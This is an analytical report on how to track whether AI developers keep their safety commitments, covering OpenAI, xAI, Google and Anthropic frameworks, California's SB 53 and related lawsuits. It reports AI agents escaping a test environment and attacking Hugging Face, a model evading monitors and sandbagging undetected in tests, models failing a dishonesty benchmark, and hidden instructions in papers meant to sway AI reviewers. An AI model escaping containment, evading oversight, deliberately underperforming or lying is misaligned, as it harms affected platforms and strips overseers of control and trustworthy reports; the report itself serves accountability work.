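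OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it also called the wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In the system card, OpenAI said the safeguard is needed only when a model has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company's tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

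The Midas Project has the stronger argument. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before releasing the model, rather than in a document that came out at the same time. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz didn't see any either. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a tracker could reasonably treat a safety framework the same way.

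OpenAI's position is weak even on its own reading, because the company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It was also unsure about the model's cyber capability, but there it assumed the worse case and applied the High rating, whereas for autonomy it assumed the better case and left out the safeguard. The Midas Project also noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

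A tracker should record the misalignment safeguard separately from the other High safeguards. It can defensibly mark that safeguard "broken", as long as it shows OpenAI's interpretation next to the verdict.

The dispute came back in July 2026, when agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The attack is not evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, but the newer models clearly could work independently for long periods, so even under OpenAI's reading, they would now need the safeguard. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Johnston, of the Midas Project, asking "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI had at least addressed the subject by then, in a section on misalignment risks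 and internal deployment in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for a model that followed GPT-5.3-Codex.

The attack also started a second argument about wording. If a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the attacking models seemed to have reached that level. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report. Johnston thought a plain reading supported the experts, but he noted that the definition mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and that it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face met that condition.

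### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's case is simpler because the promise contains a number. In August 2025, according to Gallagher, xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK. This benchmark tests whether a model under pressure will make statements that contradict what it otherwise gives as true. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%.

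xAI justified the release by arguing that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The company doesn't seem to dispute the score, which was almost 22 percentage points over the limit, so the only question is which models the limit covered. Gallagher calls the threshold clear and mentions no exception for coding models. If the framework contains none, xAI broke its promise within a week of making it. An exception that a company announces only when it needs one is a new rule, and a tracker should date it accordingly.

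xAI might still have had a sensible reason for wanting the exception, since people mostly use a coding model to write programs and not to answer questions of fact. Gallagher thinks the danger is arguably greater for such models, because they often act as agents. An agent that lies about which commands it has run could do real damage. This argument is about whether xAI's rule was a good one, though, and a tracker can leave it open and still record that the company didn't follow the rule.

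xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking passed narrowly. Gallagher gives it an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold, but must mean a dishonesty rate. A model that was honest only 49% of the time could have been dishonest up to 51% of the time and failed. Anyone who copied the phrase into a record without checking it could turn a pass into a breach.

### Google's upgraded Deep Think

Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to running new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult reasoning problems. The upgraded version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

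That looks like a material increase, but some of it may not come from the upgrade. Deep Think uses more computation per answer than Gemini 3 Pro, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison.

When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had carried out the additional safety evaluations mentioned earlier. The two answers are compatible, because Google could have run tests that it thought its framework didn't require.

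A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

The promise requires Google to evaluate the model but doesn't mention publishing the results. Google says it did the evaluation, so the wording alone can't settle whether Google broke the promise, and "undetermined" is the right verdict. Google could resolve most of the dispute by stating which model Deep Think used and when the additional tests were run.

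### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside its Preparedness Framework. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's SB 53. It covers four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for every risk except manipulation.

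In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by not publishing risk tiers. The system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 (June), GPT-5.6 itself (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September) do not mention the tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

Forlini's article describes the framework as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in all four categories, with set mitigations for each tier. OpenAI's actual wording is weaker:

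| Question | OpenAI's wording | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Must OpenAI use tiers? | It estimates risks with them "where appropriate and practicable" | OpenAI can decide when to use them |
| Do they cover all four risks? | Its approach to harmful manipulation "remains exploratory" | There is no tier to assign for manipulation |
| Does each tier require particular safeguards? | It "implements appropriate safety mitigations" | No safeguard belongs to a particular tier |
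| Must OpenAI publish the results? | Results "are documented" in a model report, and OpenAI publishes details when a model launches | It has to publish something, but not expressly the tier |

The last row best supports the Midas Project's case. OpenAI also writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. For the three releases, it either did this review and left the tiers out of the system cards or skipped the review, which would be worse. TensorFeed, an unsigned online summary, adds that SB 53 requires a developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment before deployment. A developer that lists loss of control among its catastrophic risks should presumably cover it there, whether or not it gives a number.

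OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages serious risks and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. OpenAI had written much the same when it published that document. It did not explain in either statement why the tiers are missing.

For cyber risks, the missing tier makes little practical difference. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tier 3 in the newer framework has almost the same definition, so a reader can infer that the model belongs in Tier 3.

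The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so readers can't infer that tier from another rating. They have to compare OpenAI's test results with its definitions themselves:

| Tier | What the definition includes | Published evidence on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deceives in "narrow, highly prompted scenarios" | Consistent: most of the findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring |
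| 2 | Can "reliably evade detection" across several evaluation methods | Unclear: it escaped detection when deliberately underperforming, but evaded internal monitors only "sometimes" in sabotage tests |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion | OpenAI does not report that it meets the first part |

Astra could therefore belong in Tier 1 or Tier 2, depending on how often a model has to evade detection before it counts as doing so "reliably". OpenAI has the full results and could easily answer this, but it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, which might explain why it is reluctant to commit to a number.

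A tracker can report that OpenAI published three system cards without a loss-of-control assessment under its own legal framework. It should not report that OpenAI broke a promise to publish risk tiers, because the framework contains no explicit promise to do so. A rating of "partly kept" seems fair for OpenAI's broader promise to publish details of its assessments.

### How SB 53 gives a promise legal force

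SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and not to mislead anyone about whether they follow it. Nolan puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. California's attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If each of the three releases without tiers counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

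xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, before California enacted SB 53, so the company's promise about MASK was voluntary at the time.

Whether a promise is legally binding also depends on which document contains it. In February, the Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. In July, Nolan described the same framework as voluntary, and by then OpenAI had named a different document as its legal framework. If OpenAI today repeated what it did with GPT-5.3-Codex, it could argue that it had departed only from a voluntary policy. That argument might fail, because OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices. Anthropic also has a separate document for legal compliance. For each commitment, a tracker should note whether a law enforces it and from what date.

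The legal document may not cover every model either. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has deployed externally, and to internal models only "in some cases". One of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so anyone bringing a case based only on the framework would first have to show that it covered that model.

New York and Illinois will soon have similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could presumably ask to see unpublished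 tests like the ones Google says it ran on Deep Think.

### Laws against misleading customers and investors

Consumer-protection law can apply to almost any public statement, including ones too vague for a tracker to score. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To decide whether a statement is fraudulent under this law, courts generally ask whether it was likely to deceive the public. That test makes it harder for a company that tells people its tests are secure to rely on a technical reading of a phrase such as "in conjunction with".

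Other states have comparable laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI under one. In August 2026, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether it had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Private groups can sometimes use these laws too. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a court order rather than damages. Executives' forecasts can become evidence in such cases. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups cite company leaders'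 warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Securities law would matter if a developer repeated its safety promises while selling shares to the public. A company is liable for false or misleading statements in its offering documents if they concern something important to investors, and both investors and the regulator can sue. Courts tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism about safety. A specific false statement, such as that the company had followed its framework at every release, would be much riskier.

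Nobody seems to have brought such a case over a developer's safety framework. The campaigners' website *OpenAI Report Card* mentions that ten state attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, before a possible share offering by OpenAI. Their letter was about Altman's personal business interests, not the company's safety promises.

### What regulators did

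Regulators have responded much more visibly to the Hugging Face attack than to the Midas Project's allegations. After the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, the office does not seem to have announced any decision on the complaint. It may have investigated privately, so a tracker shouldn't treat the lack of an announcement as a finding in OpenAI's favour.

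OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. Less than two weeks later, on 3 August, Iowa announced that it was leading a coalition of 15 states, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show they were safe. It also asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful conduct. The states thought OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

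Other investigations overlap with these. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of states was investigating OpenAI in June, before the attack. OpenAI said it was cooperating. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

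### California's suit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the most important legal test so far of OpenAI's public statements about safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September, sent a subpoena on 30 September and filed the complaint on 16 November.

The suit relies on OpenAI's public statements. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (environments isolated from the outside world) strong enough to contain them. He calls these statements misleading because OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with "its own internal policies". The suit's opening paragraphs describe the assurances in general terms and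 do not quote a particular clause of a safety framework.

OpenAI's frameworks contain assurances of this kind, such as "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", where egress means outgoing network connections. This is a claim about current practice, and the attack doesn't necessarily make it false. OpenAI could have restricted the connections, and the agents could still have got around the restrictions. Compliance with a framework would depend on whether the restrictions existed. Under consumer-protection law, a court could also consider whether the sentence was misleading about how secure the tests were.

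The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law. An Unfair Competition Law claim can also rest on the violation of another statute, so a violation of SB 53 could still support it. The nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that the public shares, so Bonta could win it even if everything OpenAI had published was accurate.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told the public about only 27 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, although it admitted to more than 80 when investigators asked, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. A tracker that relied on OpenAI's public disclosures would have recorded at most a third of them. However, the two figures may use different definitions, and the court has not yet tested either.

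OpenAI rejects the accusation. A spokesperson argued that California's suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta is asking for court orders, the return of improperly obtained money, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, 400 times as much. But the penalties could add up to a large sum if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The court orders might matter more to OpenAI than the money.

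### OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general

California can also hold OpenAI to promises the company made directly to the state. In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Bonta's office, and in return Bonta did not object to its restructuring. The restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit company that can eventually sell shares to the public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has followed the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the memorandum and a related statement from Delaware's attorney general. In its view, the most important is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security.

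A year later, campaigners assessed OpenAI in *OpenAI Report Card*. On nonprofit control, they concluded that it had "Met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The verdict rules used for other promises give the following results for three of the concessions:

| Concession | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint, within a year, another director who sits only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on 9 September 2026 | Kept |
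| Staff and fund the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee properly | The committee exists; campaigners doubt that it has enough capacity | Undetermined |
| Consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Directors make these decisions in private | Undetermined |

OpenAI promised one additional director and appointed Christiano. The campaigners were unimpressed because the appointment came only weeks before the deadline and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Their concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but whether Bonta should have asked for more is separate from whether OpenAI kept its promise.

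In the report card, the campaigners also criticise OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission statement and dissolving several safety teams. Both may be bad signs, but the campaigners cite no term of the memorandum that forbids either, so a tracker would need to record them separately from the concessions.

Only someone with access to the Foundation's records could resolve the two undetermined verdicts. Bonta is the obvious person to request those records, since OpenAI made the promises to his office. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, has been pressing him to intervene.

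### Who decides what the words mean

When a company releases a model, only the company has decided what its framework requires. As Gallagher notes, no independent body can settle a dispute over the wording before release. OpenAI applied its own reading to GPT-5.3-Codex, and xAI did the same with Grok Code Fast 1. A watchdog can publish a different reading, but the company doesn't have to accept it.

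After the release, who decides whether a promise was broken depends on the kind of promise. Under SB 53, the attorney general decides whether to bring a case, and a court decides what the framework means. If the attorney general does nothing, the dispute stays open. In a consumer-protection case, a court interprets the company's public statements, and private groups may be able to bring the case themselves. If a promise was purely voluntary and misled nobody, as may be true of xAI's, there may be no one with the authority to decide.

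Bonta's office has unusual influence because it enforces SB 53, is suing OpenAI under older laws, and is a party to the company's memorandum. No court seems to have interpreted a developer's safety framework under SB 53 yet, so even a narrow ruling on one disputed phrase would help trackers judge similar promises.

Gallagher wants an outside body to write the standards. In the United States, a private board of experts sets accounting rules for public companies under the oversight of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. Governments would choose the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards now, and Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical details.

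A body with a narrower role, only interpreting the rules that companies have already written, could avoid much of Ball's objection. For example, OpenAI could have asked such a body in January 2026 whether a High cyber rating alone required the misalignment safeguard, and published the answer before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

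## How can developers game a tracker?

A developer games a tracker when it improves its record on the tracker without improving its conduct. Most ways of doing this are legal, and some are hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. Companies rarely leave evidence of their motives, so a documented case usually shows that a method would work but doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive.

### Vague wording

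A company that makes an ambiguous promise can wait for a complaint and then choose the meaning that fits what it did. OpenAI's argument that its framework was "ambiguous" about GPT-5.3-Codex had this effect, whatever the company intended.

A promise can also depend on a condition that only the company can judge. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, and to get an outside review of any report that covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. A report is significantly redacted if Anthropic's leaders, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust that appoints some of its directors, judge that readers could not assess the report's conclusions without the missing parts.

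Readers soon pointed out that the first condition was unclear. It could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is probably easier, because progress also depends on computing power. On 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the policy, Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.1, which specifies that the condition means the pace of progress. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review.

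As with OpenAI's 20% pledge, the best countermeasure is to ask early, before the company knows which answer will suit it.

### Weakening a promise before it falls due

A company can't break a promise it has already withdrawn. Two changes Anthropic made in spring 2025 show how much timing can matter. At the time, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models.

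Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, so under the original promise the tests for ASL-4 would have been due at about that time.

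The other change came on 14 May, shortly before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that misuse was more likely to come from users who got round its safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some people at Anthropic thought the standard did cover technical staff with authorised access to the model, while others had always understood it to be lower. He considers covering those staff "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but the edit also removed a requirement that the company would probably have failed to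 meet.

When a developer changes or withdraws a promise, a tracker should judge the developer's conduct against the old version and record when that version would have applied. A promise withdrawn days before that date deserves more scrutiny than one withdrawn years before.

### Silent edits

Some edits are public but hard to notice. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, about ASL-4. The article later clarified that Anthropic's version history page did not explicitly highlight the change, but that a linked document with the edits marked discussed it.

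Anthropic's two summaries of its March 2025 update still differ. On its history page, Anthropic describes "minor updates" and mentions the new promise to reconsider its thresholds but not the promise it replaced, so somebody who read only that page would not learn that a commitment had been dropped. In the changelog at the end of the policy, Anthropic says it has "decided not to maintain" the old commitment.

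Trackers should therefore compare the full documents, including PDFs, and not rely on the company's summaries. They can also press developers to promise a complete changelog. Anthropic has promised to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences, so an unrecorded change would now itself break a promise.

### Disclosing what the rubric counts

Scorecards publish their criteria partly so that companies know what to improve, but a company can use the criteria to improve only its documents. Since SaferAI's researchers checked only whether a framework contained a commitment, a company could copy their suggested improvements into its next framework, gain points and change nothing else. Nobody seems to have shown that a developer has done this.

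Developers can earn credit more easily by signing commitments. Four of the nine companies in the summer 2026 AI Safety Index had no safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute reports that only signing relevant commitments raised their scores in that domain. Mistral AI was one of the four, and it got this credit although it had broken its Seoul promise to publish a framework. A broken promise shouldn't earn points, even though the credit did not lift Mistral above an F and the company could hardly have signed in 2024 to raise its score in an index that first graded it in 2026.

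Targets can also distort the work of people acting in good faith. Karnofsky writes that the ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have improved its overall security. A scorecard that counted only the prominent measures would not have shown any such neglect.

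To counter this, scorers could pair each criterion about disclosure with one about practice, checked through an outside test, incident records or staff interviews. They could also add a few criteria after the deadline for evidence, so that companies can't prepare for them. Changing too many criteria would make editions hard to compare, so two, the number the AI Safety Index added in summer 2026, seems sensible.

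### Text that sways automated readers

Researchers have found that language models that grade text tend to favour longer answers, and that instructions hidden in a text can raise its grade. In 2025, Nikkei reported that some academic papers contained hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. There seems to be no known case involving an AI developer's safety documents.

Even without hiding anything, a developer might use repeated, confident assurances to sway a model that already gives "kept" verdicts too readily, as Gemma 4 31B did on the IPO statements. A tracker can test for this by adding a few reassuring sentences with no new commitments to a saved copy of a framework. If the verdicts become more favorable, the model is responding to tone. The tracker should also compare the text its software extracts with what a person sees on the page.

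Documents that software can't easily read cause the opposite problem. When Anthropic published its legal compliance framework in December 2025, forum users couldn't readily copy or download the text. One of them asked Claude to get the file, and it found a PDF behind the page. The cause may just have been the outside service that hosts the document, but a tracker that relied on ordinary page monitoring could have saved a blank page.

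### A strict voluntary policy beside a thin legal one

That document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is Anthropic's official framework under SB 53. The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company with two policies can take credit for the stricter one while a regulator enforces only the weaker one. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's arrangement works this way, because the legal framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

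Anthropic explained the split in its announcement, writing that the voluntary policy would describe what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In version 3.0, it added that it wants to keep that policy focused on the most important measures, not on every legal obligation. A less flattering reason would also apply to any company. Fines make ambitious promises riskier, so lawyers will want fewer of them in the legal document.

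Although the legal framework is narrower in some respects, it covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy leaves these out without explaining why. Someone who read only the voluntary policy might think that Anthropic had stopped assessing those risks.

A tracker should compare the two documents clause by clause, because readers can easily misjudge what the law protects. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". This referred to transparency practices, which the company has since expanded. But many readers would have assumed that the law also protected Anthropic's best-known promise, which the company withdrew about two months later.

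### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, said that the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer. Williams and Freund explain that this version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

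Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general promise with narrower ones that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
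| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Some competitors have such models without strong safeguards | No promise to delay |

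The last row matters most, because Anthropic considers the situation it describes likely. The other promises would be hard to check, because outsiders can't see Anthropic's evidence about its competitors' unreleased models. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but any company already has that freedom.

Anthropic also promised that, whatever others do, it will keep its ASL-3 protections or better, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and about once a year commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments". Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it broke even these unconditional promises.

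### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) says it expected its thresholds to give clear warnings, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

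Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It doubted that it could meet the highest safety levels alone. The research organisation RAND describes the strongest of its own standards for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". One way to game a promise like Anthropic's is to define the higher levels so that they are easy to meet. Anthropic writes that it could have done this, but that doing so would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

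Karnofsky worried most about the effect on Anthropic's own judgment. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could be extremely damaging to the business. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't check that.

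Karnofsky's account matters to anyone designing a tracker because the stricter a promise is, the more a company gains by deciding that its condition hasn't been met. A tracker that accepts the company's test results will then record a kept promise. Having an independent body decide whether a model has crossed a threshold would remove much of this temptation while keeping the promise in place. That would not satisfy Karnofsky, though, because he also thinks a company pausing alone would usually be a bad idea. He expects some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity and the public to see it as a false alarm.

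### The critics' reading

Critics mostly accept that the competitive pressure is real but disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter reports that Anthropic employees said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another says the change broke a meaningful promise that people had relied on when making career decisions. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In his post, he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

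Gallagher sees the change as the predictable result of letting companies write their own rules. She quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". On this view, the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, which is close to the company's own explanation. But Gallagher wants to replace the promise with enforceable standards, while Anthropic replaced it mainly with more transparency.

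Others were more sympathetic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments but considers it more honest to break them officially now than silently later. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, then came to prefer an open withdrawal to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable danger would attract much less attention than a pause.

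The exception doesn't change the "abandoned" verdict on the pause commitment, because Anthropic replaced the promise instead of using the exception.

The verdict doesn't cover the similar promise Anthropic made in Seoul. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists the Seoul text among the commitments related to its safety policies, even though the company now says it can't promise to follow its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text allows changes if the company explains them. A tracker should ask Anthropic whether it still considers itself bound to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds.

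### Promising less

The surest way to avoid broken promises is to make fewer of them. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or voided their pledges to pause:

| Developer | What reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a pause on its own with one that depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do |
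| Google DeepMind | Effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework |
| Meta | Also moved backwards on pausing |

These reviewers' summaries don't quote the old and new clauses, so a tracker would need to compare the documents before recording a verdict for each company. Because the index also doesn't date every change, it can't show whether the others followed Anthropic, as Williams and Freund had feared, or whether all four responded to the same competition.

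At about the same time, some of these companies began to speak more favourably about pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each statement supports a pause only if several companies in several countries stop together on verifiable terms, and none defines what would start or end one. A tracker that counted supportive statements would have recorded progress while the companies' actual promises became weaker.

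### Does tracking punish the companies that promise most?

A forum user suggested a "wall of shame" for AI companies that break their safety promises, and proposed Stein-Perlman, of AI Lab Watch, for the job. The person who replied, almost certainly Stein-Perlman, was already tracking such things and objected that a wall of shame discourages companies from making promises that anyone could check. A company that makes many real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none, but only the first would appear on the wall.

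Karnofsky's post contains some evidence that developers will promise less if they expect to be criticised for changing their promises. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" original policy if he had known that people would treat later changes as dishonourable. That would have had a downside, because he also believes that the policy made Anthropic's models harder to misuse than they would otherwise have been. On the other hand, if companies can drop promises without damaging their reputation, nobody has much reason to rely on those promises.

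One reply to the objection is to grade every company on the same list of actions, whether or not it promised them. An invented example with ten actions shows what difference this makes:

| Company | Promised | Carried out | Promises broken | Promises kept | Actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | None to judge | 0% |
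| D | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10% |

Company A does far more than B or C, but a list of broken promises makes it look worse than both. The share of promises kept also makes A look worse than B. Only the last column ranks A first.

Another forum user suggested a table that would rate a promise above no promise. That would give developers credit even for promises they don't keep. If each unfulfilled promise earned half a point, company D would get 5.5 points out of ten and B only 2, even though B does twice as much. Trackers can usefully score the strength of promises separately, as SaferAI's ratings do, but a strong promise shouldn't make up for failing to keep it.

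Developers can also game a tracker by withdrawing promises they haven't kept. If company A withdrew its two unkept promises just before they fell due, its share of promises kept would rise from 80% to 100%. Its score for actions would stay at 80%, but readers wouldn't learn about the withdrawals unless the tracker listed them. A detailed policy has more clauses to withdraw than a vague one, so the number of withdrawals alone can mislead. Readers also need to see what each withdrawn promise required.

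If the tracker records silence as a result, company C gets a visible zero instead of a blank. The entry should read "no public promise", because the company may be doing the work privately. The tracker must also check all of a company's documents before recording silence. Otherwise it would wrongly list Anthropic as silent on cyberattacks, which its legal framework covers.

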